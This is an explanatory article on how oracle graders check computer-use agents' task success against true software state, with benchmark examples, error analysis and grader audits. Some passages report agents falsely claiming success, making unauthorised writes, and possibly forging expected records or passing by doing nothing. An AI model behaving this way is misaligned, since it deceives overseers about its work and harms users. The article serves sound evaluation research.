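# Oracle-graded evaluation of computer-use agents: checking task success against ground-truth state, and the risks of proprietary environments

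## What it means to grade a computer-use agent against ground truth

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in web, desktop or mobile software by looking at the screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes or commands. Researchers measure such agents by giving them tasks in software that the researchers control and counting how many the agents complete. In oracle-graded evaluation, a program called the oracle grader judges each attempt, rather than a person or a model. When the agent stops, the grader inspects the true state of the software (its files, database records and settings) to determine whether the agent finished the task.

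Averaged over many tasks, the verdicts give the success rate that a developer publishes. Each verdict can also serve as the reward in training, the number a training procedure uses to make some behaviour more likely and some less. A wrong verdict can therefore distort both the success rate and the training. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* that neither the evaluation nor the training signal can be trusted without reliable verification.

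### One task from instruction to verdict

Suppose a research group has built a small banking app for testing agents. Its starting data holds one customer with $500 in a checking account, two saved contacts named Dana Ruiz and Dana Reyes, and an empty table of transfers. The agent's instruction is "Send $40 to Dana Ruiz."

The harness, the program that connects the model to the app, passes the agent this instruction and a screenshot of the home page. The agent replies with an action, such as a click at the coordinates of the "Transfer" button. The harness performs the click and returns a new screenshot. After a few more rounds, the agent has picked the contact, typed 40 and pressed "Send", and the app displays a green tick with the words "Transfer submitted". The agent then issues a stop action and reports that it has sent the money. If it had never stopped, the harness would have cut it off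 at a step limit. *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, allowed 15 steps in its experiments. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) has much longer tasks and allows up to 500.

The trajectory is the ordered record of observations, actions and results. The end state is the condition of the app when the agent stops, and this is what the grader checks. The attempt passes if the transfers table holds one new row, for $40 from the customer to Dana Ruiz with the status "completed", and nothing else has changed except the balance. If the server rejected the request just after the page loaded, the attempt fails because the table is still empty, even though the green tick is still on the screen.

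### The environment in formal terms

An environment is the software an agent acts in, together with its starting data, a procedure for resetting it and a grader. Researchers commonly model it as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of acting on incomplete information. In the notation of Xie and colleagues it has five parts, (S, O, A, T, R):

- S is the set of states. A state of the banking app includes every database row, any request still waiting on the server, and the page now open in the browser.
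- O is the set of observations, here the instruction and the screenshots.
- A is the set of actions: clicks, keystrokes, and special actions for waiting, for declaring the task finished and for declaring it infeasible.
- T is the transition function, which takes a state and an action to the next state: sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ).
- R is the reward function. In OSWorld it gives a number from 0 to 1 at the final step, including credit for correctly declaring an impossible task infeasible.

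The agent chooses each action from the instruction and the observations so far, and never receives the state sₜ itself. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, Sager, Meyer and colleagues give the example of a screenshot that shows only the foreground application, while the state includes every running process. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) deliberately hides a variable that determines whether a designated operation took effect, and the agent has only what its tools return. In the benchmark's finance tasks, the state consists of the ledger, the journal entries and the results of requests.

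The gap matters for grading because two different states can produce the same screenshot. For example, the screen may show a green tick both when the ledger holds a $40 transfer and when the server has rejected it. A correct grader must pass the first case and fail the second. A judge that receives only the screenshot has the same input in both cases, so unless it guesses at random, it must return the same verdict and be wrong about one of them. The agent can tell the two states apart by opening the transaction history, but a judge confined to the recording can do so only if the agent opened that history during the run.

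A grader can avoid the problem because it runs outside the agent's interface and can read all of the state. In practice, it reads only what its author specified. A banking grader that queries only the transfers table would not detect that the agent had also changed the customer's postal address. *REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues), a set of replicas of popular websites, compares the browser's stored data before and after the attempt and passes an action task only if every listed condition holds exactly. *AgentMercury* (2026) defines its grader as a function of the final state, the trajectory, a task rubric and a set of conditions hidden from the agent.

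### Four sources of a verdict

The easiest verdict to obtain is the agent's own claim. In the banking task, the agent bases that claim on the green tick and whatever else it opened. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) ran an agent on 361 OSWorld tasks and found that 64 of its 71 failed attempts ended with a claim of success. When the agent claimed success, it was right 80.7% of the time. Its overall success rate was 80.3%, so an observer learned almost nothing new from the claim. A weaker agent, which completed 32.1% of the tasks, was right in 44.9% of its claims of success.

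Agents' claims of success are less reliable when the software is faulty. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) planted recoverable faults in seven self-hosted websites, including a forged "Saved" message for a change that never reached the server. On these altered sites, 54% to 85% of the attempts that an agent declared finished had failed, depending on the agent. The researchers designed the faults to catch agents out, so these figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary websites mislead them.

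A person can grade the banking attempt by watching the recording or, better, by logging in afterwards and checking the transaction history. People can also judge what the customer wanted, which matters if the agent scheduled the payment for tomorrow. But they are slow, and they disagree. Rosset and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 89.3% between human annotators on AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 web trajectories labelled by experts. Because annotators disagree on roughly one attempt in ten, a single person's label is an unreliable standard for fine comparisons.

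A model judge is a language or vision-language model that reviews the attempt. It costs much less than a human reviewer, but it sees only what its designers pass to it. The judge from the WebVoyager benchmark receives screenshots and the agent's final answer but no list of actions. WebJudge, a later design, receives the full list of actions and a selection of relevant screenshots but not the final answer, because the agent may have made it up. In the example of the rejected transfer, either judge would see the green tick and probably nothing that contradicts it.

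The oracle grader queries the ledger directly, without using the screen or the agent's message. Its author can also keep its contents out of the agent's reach. For example, the harness in *Claw-Eval* (2026) copies the grading scripts and reference answers into the test machine only after the agent has stopped.

In practice, evaluations combine these sources. A database query cannot determine whether an email has the right tone, so *OSWorld 2.0* gives model judges 11.53% of the total score and program checks the rest. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a model judge tools for opening files and databases. It also classifies the evidence. A file read or a screenshot taken after the action is "attested", while the agent's completion message, such as "I sent the money", is only "asserted". An asserted claim can suggest where to look next but cannot by itself establish that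 the agent met a requirement. This rule seems right for any kind of judge.

### What the verdict is about

An outcome verdict is about the end state, such as whether Dana Ruiz has the $40, while a process verdict is about how the agent went about the task. Rosset and colleagues therefore score the two separately. Their outcome score is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Their process score is the share of available rubric points the agent earned, counting only the criteria that apply. If an agent does everything right until the banking app demands a one-time code that nobody gave it, it gets full process credit but fails on outcome.

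Grading by outcome lets the agent take any route, whereas comparing its actions with one recorded demonstration penalizes every other valid route. Sager and colleagues report that one web agent's success rate rose from 12% to 36% when people judged it on live websites instead of against recordings. However, outcome grading misses conduct that does not change the end state, such as opening another customer's statement. Graders can catch some of this conduct by also checking the trajectory. A flight-booking grader in *CoArena* (2026), for example, requires a nonstop itinerary in the final state and no payment step along the way.

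A grader can detect unwanted changes in the end state if it checks for them. Yin and colleagues define each task by a list of entries the agent must produce and a list of data it must leave alone. In their example, an agent told to mark five unread invoice emails as read fails if it marks only four, or if it marks all five and one unrelated message. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that call tools directly, and checks whether every change the agent made was authorised, including changes not mentioned in the goal.

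The agent that marked four of the five emails can be scored in two ways. Binary completion counts the attempt as a failure because one requirement is unmet. Partial credit scores the share of requirements met, from 0 to 1. In the banking task, an agent that leaves an unsent draft with the right contact and amount might earn two thirds, even though Dana Ruiz has received nothing.

On long tasks, partial scores are much higher than binary completion rates. *OSWorld 2.0* averages 27.25 checkpoints per task, and the best agent at its release had a partial score of 54.8% but completed only 20.6% of tasks. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 53.3% and 21.2% for its largest model on the same benchmark. Much of the gap arises because a task counts as complete only if every requirement is met. An agent that met each of 27 requirements with probability 0.9, independently, would average 90% partial credit and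 complete about 6% of tasks. Partial credit is better for distinguishing between weak agents, but a customer who wants to know whether a payment will go through needs the binary figure.

### Copies and live websites

The research group built its own bank because on a real bank's website each attempt would move real money, nobody could put the $40 back before the next attempt, and the bank would not let outsiders query its ledger. *OSWorld 2.0* runs its own versions of 31 web services, including a banking portal, to get controlled states that a program can score. This also avoids shifting layouts, blocks against automated visitors, and account histories that nobody can reproduce. Garg and colleagues fix all data and dates in their replicas so that a task always begins from the same state. They call such an environment deterministic, meaning that the same actions from the same starting state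 lead to the same result.

Testing on replicas is less realistic than testing on live sites. Garg and colleagues removed login pages and CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that screen out automated visitors) from their replicas, and they acknowledge that synthetic sites often lack the complexity of real ones. A pass therefore shows only that the agent can operate the replica. On a live site, evaluators usually have to rely on people or model judges to grade the agent, and the site may change before anyone repeats the measurement.

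### How a grader can be wrong

A grader can err in two directions, and the banking task supplies a case of each.

| | Grader marks pass | Grader marks fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent completed the task** | Correct pass: the ledger shows $40 to Dana Ruiz | False negative: the agent added the note "lunch", and the grader accepts only an empty note field |
| **Agent did not complete the task** | False positive: the agent sent $40 to Dana Reyes, and the grader checks only the amount | Correct fail: the transfers table is empty |

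*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives rules for graders that compare states, and these rules match the table. To prevent false negatives, the reference should include every state a successful agent could reach. The grader should also check both relevant and irrelevant parts of the state, which prevents false positives.

Percentages for these errors are easy to misread because they can have different denominators. In a hypothetical set of 100 attempts, 60 truly succeed. The grader passes 54 of those 60, and also 2 of the 40 failures. The false negative rate is 6 out of 60, or 10%, and the false positive rate is 2 out of 40, or 5%. But of the 44 attempts marked as failed, 6 are wrong, which is about 14%. The published score is 56%, only 4 points below the true 60%, even though the grader misjudged 8 attempts, because the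 two kinds of error partly cancel out. The errors an audit can find also depend on which attempts it examines. For *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) sampled only attempts that benchmarks had marked as failures. They point out that such a sample can reveal false negatives but not false positives.

Some wrong results come from the task rather than the grader. If the setup leaves Dana Ruiz out of the contact list, no agent can complete the task, and Dong and colleagues count this separately as a broken task. A flawed task can also let an agent pass without doing any work. τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct end state is then an unchanged database, so a state check that works as written still can't distinguish a sound refusal from doing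 nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks.

### Why "oracle" does not mean infallible

The term "oracle" comes from software testing, where a test oracle is whatever a tester uses to decide if a program's output is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 work by William Howden. According to a passage from Howden's 1981 survey, reproduced by DevelopSense, an oracle can be a table, a hand-calculated value, a simulated result or an informal description of the requirements. Anything used for this purpose is an oracle, even if it is fallible. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) uses "test oracle" in this sense for a benchmark's reward function, and then tests that function for defects.

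Barr and colleagues make the distinction exact by comparing a real oracle D with the ground truth G, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer but can be known only in the most trivial cases. D is sound if it accepts a behaviour only when G does, and complete if it accepts every behaviour that G accepts. In the terms of the table above, a sound grader has no false positives and a complete grader has no false negatives. They note that, in general, an oracle cannot be both.

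"Ground truth" thus has two meanings that are easily confused. The first is what the software contains, which a program can read from the ledger without error. The second, ground truth in the sense of G, is whether those contents match what the customer asked for. The grader can judge this only by a rule, which is its author's attempt to write down the request. The grader that accepts $40 sent to Dana Reyes reads the ledger correctly, and its mistake is in the rule.

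## How oracle graders are built

A grader's rule needs other code to put the environment into a known starting state before the agent begins and to collect the evidence after it stops. The desktop benchmark OSWorld documents one arrangement of these parts in detail, and several later benchmarks use a similar one.

### OSWorld's pipeline, step by step

Each OSWorld task has a configuration file that specifies the starting state, the evidence to collect and the functions that judge it. In one task that Xie and colleagues use as an illustration, the grader has to determine whether the agent has deleted Amazon's cookies from the Chrome browser. An attempt at such a task runs as follows:

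1. The harness starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, and restores it from a snapshot, which is a saved copy of the machine's complete state.
2. Set-up commands download the files the task needs, open programs and arrange windows.
3. The agent works through the screen until it issues the action DONE or FAIL, or reaches the step limit.
4. Post-processing commands make the evidence retrievable, for example by saving an open file or reopening a program.
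5. A getter function copies the evidence out of the virtual machine. In the cookie task, this is Chrome's cookie data.
6. An evaluator function compares the evidence with what the configuration file asks for. Here it looks for any remaining Amazon cookies.
7. The harness returns a reward of 1 for success, a fraction for a partly achieved goal, and 0 otherwise.

A separate snapshot for every task would take up gigabytes, so Xie and colleagues combine snapshots with set-up commands. This gives them 302 distinct starting states. Many of these place the agent in the middle of someone's work, with a document already open.

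Post-processing can decide whether an attempt passes. If an agent edits a spreadsheet correctly but never saves it, the attempt passes only if the harness saves the file before grading, because otherwise the file on disk still holds the old values. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 desktop tasks, attempts a final save in programs where saving matters. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark covering six desktop, mobile and web platforms, lists unsaved edits among the typical failures of agents, although some of its Windows scripts also save the file when necessary. Both policies are defensible, but the same behaviour can pass in one benchmark and fail in another.

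OSWorld's 369 tasks share 134 evaluator functions. A function that compares two spreadsheets, for example, can grade many tasks, each with its own reference file. When no existing function fits a new task, the task's author writes one and adds it to the library. The author then tries the evaluator on test cases, and two colleagues who did not write the task attempt it, looking for unclear instructions and wrong verdicts.

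### Tasks that cannot be done

Thirty of the 369 tasks ask for something impossible, such as using a feature that the software no longer has or never had. An agent earns the full reward on these tasks by issuing FAIL, so the verdict depends on what the agent declares and not on the end state.

This rule can reward an agent that does no work. An agent that immediately issued FAIL on every task would score 8.1% (30 of 369), while the best agent at the benchmark's release scored 12.24%. The same strategy would score 38% on the tasks for the image editor GIMP, because 10 of those 26 are infeasible. The effect is small compared with the scores of about 80% that some agents now reach, but reporting results on infeasible tasks separately would reveal it.

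### Getting at the evidence

Every program stores its state differently, and much of the work of building a grader goes into reading that state. For office documents, Xie and colleagues open the saved file with a parsing library and either compare it with a reference file or inspect one property, such as the page style. For Chrome, they connect to the running browser through its debugging port. For the code editor VS Code, they install a custom extension that reports the editor's internal settings. The email program Thunderbird encrypts its stored account details, so they decrypt them with a reverse-engineering tool.

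Some evidence exists only on the screen. When a task asks the agent to draft an email without sending it, the OSWorld grader reads the accessibility tree, a structured description of on-screen elements that operating systems provide for screen readers. A few tasks ask for facts that change over time, such as a researcher's citation count. For these, the getter fetches the current value from the web during grading, so the verdict depends on a website that the benchmark's developers do not control.

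Shen and colleagues add a step between fetching the raw evidence and testing it against the task's specification. Their graders convert the evidence into structured records, such as calendar events or cart items. A failed check can therefore point to the missing row or the unexpected file, which makes a wrong verdict easier to trace.

If a program still holds recent changes in memory, or in a side file next to its main database, a grader that copies only the main file will read an old state and fail a successful agent. Shen and colleagues copy the side files along with the database, force Chrome to write its stored data to disk, and for some applications keep re-reading the state until it stops changing.

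### Graders written by AI

Xie and colleagues wrote their evaluators by hand. Wei and colleagues instead have an AI agent write one verifier for each of 33 applications. A verifier is a program with an average of 17.7 query commands, each of which returns a piece of application state in a fixed format. The agent lists what can be inspected in an application, picks the most reliable way to read each item, writes the commands and tests them against the running software. A model then proposes realistic goals without seeing the list of commands, so that the tasks do not favour whatever is easiest to check. If the software exposes a proposed outcome that no command covers, the verifier gains a new command.

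Wei and colleagues then look for remaining errors by running a strong agent on about 15 easy or moderate tasks per application. A language model judges each criterion from the recording and the final state, and the verifier checks the same criteria independently. When the two disagree because of a fault in the verifier, the AI agent repairs the verifier and reruns it on the same saved final state. The AI agent may not change the task, the recording or the expected outcome.

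This procedure finds an error only when the language model and the verifier reach different verdicts. If both verdicts rest on the same misreading of the request, the error goes undetected. The calibration tasks are also easy, so they may not test the commands that harder tasks depend on.

### Answers, addresses and pages in WebArena

WebArena, a 2023 benchmark of 812 tasks on self-hosted websites, gets by with far fewer functions than OSWorld. Xie and colleagues count five. Its tasks fall into a few patterns, and the checks follow them:

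- For a question, such as the total of last month's orders, the grader compares the agent's answer with a reference. Depending on the task, it requires an exact match, looks for required phrases, or asks a language model whether the answer means the same thing.
- For a navigation task, the grader compares the address of the page on which the agent stopped with the expected address.
- For a task that changes something, the grader opens a specified page or queries the site, extracts an element and looks for the required values. After a request to post a comment, for instance, it can load the thread and search for the text.

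The last check reads the site's state and is closest to the banking grader. The address check is weaker evidence because an agent can reach the right page without understanding it, or find the right information at a different address.

WebArena Verified, a manually audited revision of the benchmark, adds a check on network events. The harness records the browser's requests and the server's responses. The grader searches this record for the request the task should have produced, comparing details such as the address, the data submitted and the status of the reply. An evaluator can run this check on the recording without keeping the website available. The check also gives evidence that a site has changed when the evaluator cannot read its database.

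However, the check assumes that the agent works through the web pages. Many sites also offer an API, an interface through which programs send requests directly. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Baya that writes a complete program for the task and then runs it against such interfaces. One of its programs changes a forum user's biography with a single request. The biography ends up correct, but the record may not contain the form submission that a browser would have sent. A grader that looks for that submission would then fail the agent even though it did what the user asked.

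Baya shows how much a grader's result can depend on the method an agent uses. When a site has a suitable API, Baya calls it for operations such as a product search. Otherwise, Baya drives a hidden browser and reads the results page. Both methods return the same kind of data to Baya's program but leave different requests in the record. Chow and colleagues therefore changed the evaluation to score outcomes instead of browser-specific traces. Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks under the changed evaluation, so this score is not directly comparable with scores from the original checks.

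### Comparing the state before and after

A grader that checks only the end state may not distinguish changes made during the attempt from data that was already there. Comparing copies of the data from before and after the attempt shows what changed.

Garg and colleagues use this method for the action tasks in REAL, which has 112 tasks on replicas of 11 websites. Each replica keeps its data in local storage, a small store in the user's browser. When the agent finishes, the harness captures that storage and applies the exact-match conditions described earlier. For tasks that ask a question, a language model grades the agent's answer against a task-specific rubric. A task that combines an action and a question, such as finding a place the user stayed before and booking it again, can require the agent to pass both checks.

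Local storage is easy for a grader to read, but the agent can also change it. REAL lets agents control the browser through its developer tools, which can run arbitrary code inside the page, including code that writes to local storage. An agent could in principle create the expected records without using the website's buttons. Shen and colleagues prevent similar workarounds by restricting desktop agents to mouse and keyboard commands and forbidding access to a shell, the text interface for operating-system commands.

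Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, compare the whole database after each attempt with a golden state, a stored copy of what the database should contain if the attempt is correct. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox-Bench, has 507 business tasks in areas such as insurance and hotel booking. Its agents call software tools directly instead of using a screen. The grader checks whether the final database differs from the golden state, then lists the fields that differ. Missing updates, wrong values, duplicate records and changes to unrelated customers' records all count as mismatches. The agent may reach the correct state by any route.

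The databases are small enough to make this practical. The retail one has 22 tables and 86 rows. But using a single golden state limits the tasks. Li and colleagues exclude requests with several defensible outcomes because they have no single correct database state.

### The $40 transfer as a program

The banking task can use the same method. In the pseudocode below, `before` and `after` are copies of the bank's database from the start and end of the attempt.

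```
wanted(row):
    return row.sender    == CUSTOMER_ID
       and row.recipient == DANA_RUIZ_ID
       and row.amount    == 40.00
       and row.status    == "completed"

grade(before, after):
    # The task must not be done already
    if before.balance != 500.00 or any wanted(row) in before.transfers:
        return ERROR

    new_rows = rows in after.transfers whose id is not in before.transfers

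    # The intended change
    intended = count(new_rows) == 1 and wanted(new_rows[0])

    # No other change
    expected = copy of before
    if intended:
        add new_rows[0] to expected.transfers
        expected.balance = before.balance - 40.00
    untouched = (after == expected, ignoring last_login)

    return PASS if intended and untouched, else FAIL
```

The starting check guards against a failed reset. If an earlier attempt's transfer is still in the table, a simpler grader that looks for any $40 payment to Dana Ruiz would pass an agent that did nothing. A harness can run this check before the agent starts to avoid a useless attempt. Shen and colleagues do this for their simulated bank and other custom applications. Li and colleagues also require their graders to reject an agent that takes no action.

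The test for the intended change uses the recipient's identifier, not her first name, so a payment to Dana Reyes fails. It requires exactly one new row, so an agent that clicks "Send" twice and pays $80 also fails. It does not constrain the note field, and the expected state includes the new row as it stands, so an agent that adds the note "lunch" passes. This avoids the false negative described earlier.

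The test for other changes compares everything else in the database, including the saved contacts and the customer's postal address. Its author has to decide which fields to ignore. For example, opening the app may update the time of the last login, and a test that compared this field would then fail every agent. The test can't detect unwanted changes to ignored fields, so the list of them should be short.

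Dates need the same care, because whether a transfer counts as completed or scheduled depends on today's date. A task written in June could mean something different by August, so Shen and colleagues fix the date inside their bank at June 1, 2026.

### Changes nobody asked for

Comparing the full state is feasible for a small database but much harder for a desktop computer. An operating system continually rewrites logs, caches and temporary files, so comparing the full disk would turn up many changes the agent did not intend. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they found no efficient way to detect side effects in OSWorld.

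*Task Success Is Not Enough* (October 2026) takes a different route with SABench, a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks for agents that call tools. Its grader works from the trajectory. It extracts every successful write, meaning any call that changed something, and compares the writes with a list of those that the request authorised:

CD(τ) = W(τ) \ (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit)

Here τ is the trajectory, W(τ) is the set of successful writes, A_explicit is the set of writes the task's author lists as authorised, and A_implicit is the set of minor bookkeeping writes that are also allowed, such as marking an email as read after replying to it. The backslash means "everything in the first set that is not in the second". CD stands for collateral damage, and an attempt caused some if the resulting set is not empty. Separately, the grader replays the writes on a copy of the starting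 state and checks whether the result meets the user's goal.

One of the benchmark's tasks, numbered E-CH-2-001, shows the procedure from start to verdict:

- The instruction asks the agent to respond to a client's urgent complaint about API timeouts.
- The starting state holds the complaint in the inbox and a linked internal ticket about the same problem, still open.
- The authorised set contains one write, a reply to the original sender of the complaint. The goal condition is that such a reply exists.
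- The agent reads the complaint and sends the reply. It then also adds a comment to the internal ticket.
- The replay confirms the reply, so the goal check passes. The comment is outside the authorised set, so the grader records collateral damage and labels it internal, because nobody outside the organisation can see it.

Four of the eleven models tested made the extra comment. A grader that checked only for the reply would have passed all four. A golden-state comparison would also catch the comment, because it remains in the ticket store. The trajectory can reveal more, such as an unauthorised write that the agent later reversed.

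Across 2,211 attempts, 12.8% of those that met the goal also included an unauthorised write. This figure overstates how often agents do the requested work and also make an unauthorised write. In the 45 ambiguous tasks, the right response is to ask a question, so they have no goal conditions and the goal check passes automatically. On the other 156 tasks, where the agent had work to do, the figure is 4.1%.

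The result also depends on which writes the grader's author treats as permitted. Some users would welcome a comment on the linked ticket. When three people judged 106 candidate writes, they reached no decisive majority on 28. Counting only writes visible outside the organisation halves the overall rate of collateral damage, from 15.2% to 7.6%. A grader can apply such a rule consistently, but its author still has to judge what users want when choosing the rule.

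An application can support these checks by keeping its own log of events. The custom applications in OS-Omni record each submitted checkout, posted review or created transfer. Their graders use the log to tell whether an action belongs to the current attempt and to detect duplicates. The graders enforce an order between actions only if the instruction states one, so an agent loses no credit for browsing in an unusual order.

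### Verdicts other than pass and fail

A grader can also fail to reach a verdict because the virtual machine crashes, the bank's server stops responding, or the grader has a bug. Recording such an attempt as a failure would blame the agent for a fault in the test. The graders in OS-Omni can therefore return four results: PASS, FAIL, UNDETERMINED and ERROR.

An error means that something in the test broke, while an undetermined verdict means that everything worked but the evidence does not show whether the task succeeded. In the banking task, the new transfer might still be "pending" when the grader reads the database. The pseudocode above would return FAIL, but a more careful grader would wait, read the database again and report an undetermined result if the transfer was still pending.

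These extra results affect the published score because the evaluator can either count them in the denominator or leave them out. Suppose 100 attempts yield 60 passes, 30 failures and 10 errors. The success rate is 60% if the errors count as failures and 66.7% if the evaluator excludes them. Shen and colleagues recommend reporting the rate of invalid runs next to the success rate, which lets readers compute both figures.

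Excluding errors can still bias the result. If an agent damages a spreadsheet so badly that the grader cannot open it, the grader may return an error even though the agent caused the problem. The evaluator has to check why each error occurred before excluding it. When a program cannot list all the acceptable outcomes of a request, Shen and colleagues have a person inspect the final files and the recording. The reviewer must also explain why the automatic check was insufficient.

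### Partial credit and OSWorld 2.0

The rule in Thinkingbox-Bench is strict. With m checks c₁ to c_m, each returning 0 or 1, the verdict is their product, so one failed check makes the whole attempt a failure. Wei and colleagues use the same kind of checks but compute the reward as a fraction:

R = N_pass / N_total

N_pass is the number of checks that pass, and N_total is the number of checks in the task, which averages 6.9. The choice between completion rate and average reward changes how far apart agents appear. GPT-5.4 completed 68.3% of the OpenComputer tasks with an average reward of 88.4%, while Gemini 3 Flash completed 16.4% with an average reward of 37.0%. GPT-5.4 completed about four times as many tasks but earned only 2.4 times the reward.

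The formula gives every check equal weight, including checks that nothing has gone wrong. If the two tests in the banking grader were scored this way, an agent that did nothing would score 1/2, because it left the rest of the database untouched. An agent that sent the $40 correctly but also changed the customer's address would score the same, and one that paid Dana Ruiz twice would score 0. An author can avoid crediting inaction by counting the "no other change" test only after the intended change has occurred, or by subtracting the score an idle agent would receive.

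OSWorld 2.0 gives partial credit on much longer tasks. Its 108 tasks use 31 self-hosted websites and contain about 2,900 checkpoints, or roughly 27 per task. Model judges account for 11.53% of the score, which would be about three checkpoints in an average task if all checkpoints had equal weight.

Given that share, a model judge's errors could move the benchmark's average partial score by at most 11.53 percentage points, even if every model-based check were wrong. That limit doesn't apply to binary completion, because one wrong verdict on one checkpoint is enough to turn a completed task into a failure.

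The same applies to errors in the program checks. Suppose each of 27 checks wrongly rejects correct work 1% of the time, independently of the others. An agent that did everything right would lose only 1% of its partial credit on average, but the grader would mark about 24% of its attempts incomplete, since 1 − 0.99²⁷ ≈ 0.24. Splitting a long task into many checkpoints makes the partial score more informative, but each checkpoint has to be correspondingly more reliable.

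### What the approach gains and what it demands

A program that applies the same rule to the same end state returns the same verdict each time. With the SABench grader, anyone can also replay a published trajectory and recompute its verdict without the original environment. A mistaken rule gives the same wrong verdict every time, but this repeatability makes the mistake possible to find and fix. The evaluator can then regrade old attempts if their end states still exist.

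Grading an attempt by comparing databases also adds little to the cost of running the agent. Li and colleagues ran every model 20 times on each of 507 tasks, or 10,140 attempts per model, and human graders could hardly keep up with that volume.

Because the grader can read hidden state, most verdicts do not depend on what the screen shows or what the agent claims. The exceptions are tasks where the response is itself the result, such as questions and OSWorld's infeasible tasks. The drawback is that the grader can miss false statements to the user. In 477 of the 507 Thinkingbox-Bench tasks, the grader does not check the agent's final message, so an agent can process a refund correctly, tell the customer the refund was refused, and still pass.

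Building oracle graders mainly takes human labour. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours over three months creating OSWorld, or nearly five hours per task, including about two on the evaluator. AI-written verifiers reduce this labour, but someone still has to check that they are correct.

The software must also be open to inspection. Xie and colleagues chose Ubuntu and open-source applications partly because these are easier to set up and inspect. Commercial services rarely give outsiders such access, so Shen and colleagues built their own 18 applications, including the bank, a shop and a ride-hailing service. These 18 applications appear in 180 of their 300 tasks.

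Both demands influence which tasks enter a benchmark. Authors favour requests with one clear outcome in software whose state they can read, and leave out work whose quality is a matter of judgement or whose results are stored on someone else's server. A high score is therefore good evidence about the kinds of task included, but much weaker evidence about the rest of what people do with computers.

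## Audits of verdicts on recorded attempts

Two research groups published audits in 2026 in which they rechecked graders' verdicts on recorded attempts. One covered 150 attempts from five benchmarks, and the other covered every task in a shortened version of WebArena. In both, about one in ten recorded failures was actually a success. Neither group rechecked the recorded passes, so the audits don't measure false positives or show whether the published scores are too low overall.

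### 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks

Dong and colleagues took 57 of the 150 failed attempts in their July 2026 audit from three agents' runs on OSWorld-Verified, the repaired 2025 version of OSWorld. The other 93 came from *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) and cover four web benchmarks: WebArena; VisualWebArena, whose tasks depend on images; WorkArena, which uses ServiceNow's business software; and AssistantBench, which asks questions about the live web. The researchers drew a fixed number from each benchmark, so the pooled result describes this mix of attempts.

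Reviewers classed each attempt as a genuine failure, a false negative, a broken task or, if the recording did not settle the question, "unclear".

Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, labelled all 150 attempts from the full recordings. They disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure on 74. Two groups of people then labelled those 74 and another 30 on which the models had agreed, without seeing the models' labels or each other's. If the two groups agreed, their label was final. If they disagreed, a majority vote decided it. The final labels for the other 46 attempts come from the two models alone.

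| Benchmark | What the grader checks | Failures reviewed | False negatives | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the virtual machine and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% | 9.8–29.4% |
| WebArena | Answer text, page address, page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% | 9.7–41.9% |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% | 4.5–32.1% |
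| WorkArena | Records and fields in ServiceNow | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0–13.8% |
| AssistantBench | Answer text against a reference | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% | 9.7–41.9% |
| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% | 10.4–22.0% |

Dong and colleagues report the interval in the last row. The intervals for individual benchmarks use the same formula, the Wilson interval, with each benchmark's counts. The 15.3% total combines 10.7% false negatives and 4.7% broken tasks. Another 3.3% of attempts remained unclear.

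In one of the false negatives, from WebArena, the agent had to find which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. It listed all five correctly, but the grader marked the attempt as failed. A broken OSWorld task required the battery percentage, but the virtual machine has no battery and the system folder that would hold the figure is empty. On AssistantBench, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from the next.

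The two kinds of error need different corrections. A false negative is a success missing from the score, so an evaluator should count it as a pass. A broken task provides no evidence about the agent, so an evaluator should repair it or drop it from the denominator rather than count it as a pass. The relevant figure for the reliability of the graders themselves is 10.7%.

The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. Zero errors in 24 attempts is compatible with a true rate as high as 13.8%, so the interval overlaps with OSWorld's. It's still plausible that WorkArena's graders are more reliable, because filling in particular fields of a record has few correct end states, while editing a document or picture often has many. OSWorld's graders also read the true state of the software, yet 14.0% of the failures they recorded were successes reached in a way the grader's author had not anticipated.

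The 95% intervals cover only sampling error, and the choice of reviewer matters about as much. On the 104 attempts that both people and models labelled, one model judged 7.7% of the failure verdicts wrong, while one human group judged 20.2% wrong. The two human groups agreed with each other 85.6% of the time. Agreement is probably higher on ordinary attempts, because this subset includes every case on which the models disagreed.

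Overruling an oracle grader from a recording is also risky, because the recording may not show the hidden state that the grader read. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, point out that even people struggle to judge some tasks from screenshots for this reason. If an edit looks right on screen but was never saved to disk, an auditor could mistake the grader's correct verdict for a false negative. Auditors can also miss real grader errors when they have less evidence. When Dong and colleagues withheld the screenshots, one model found 8 false negatives instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

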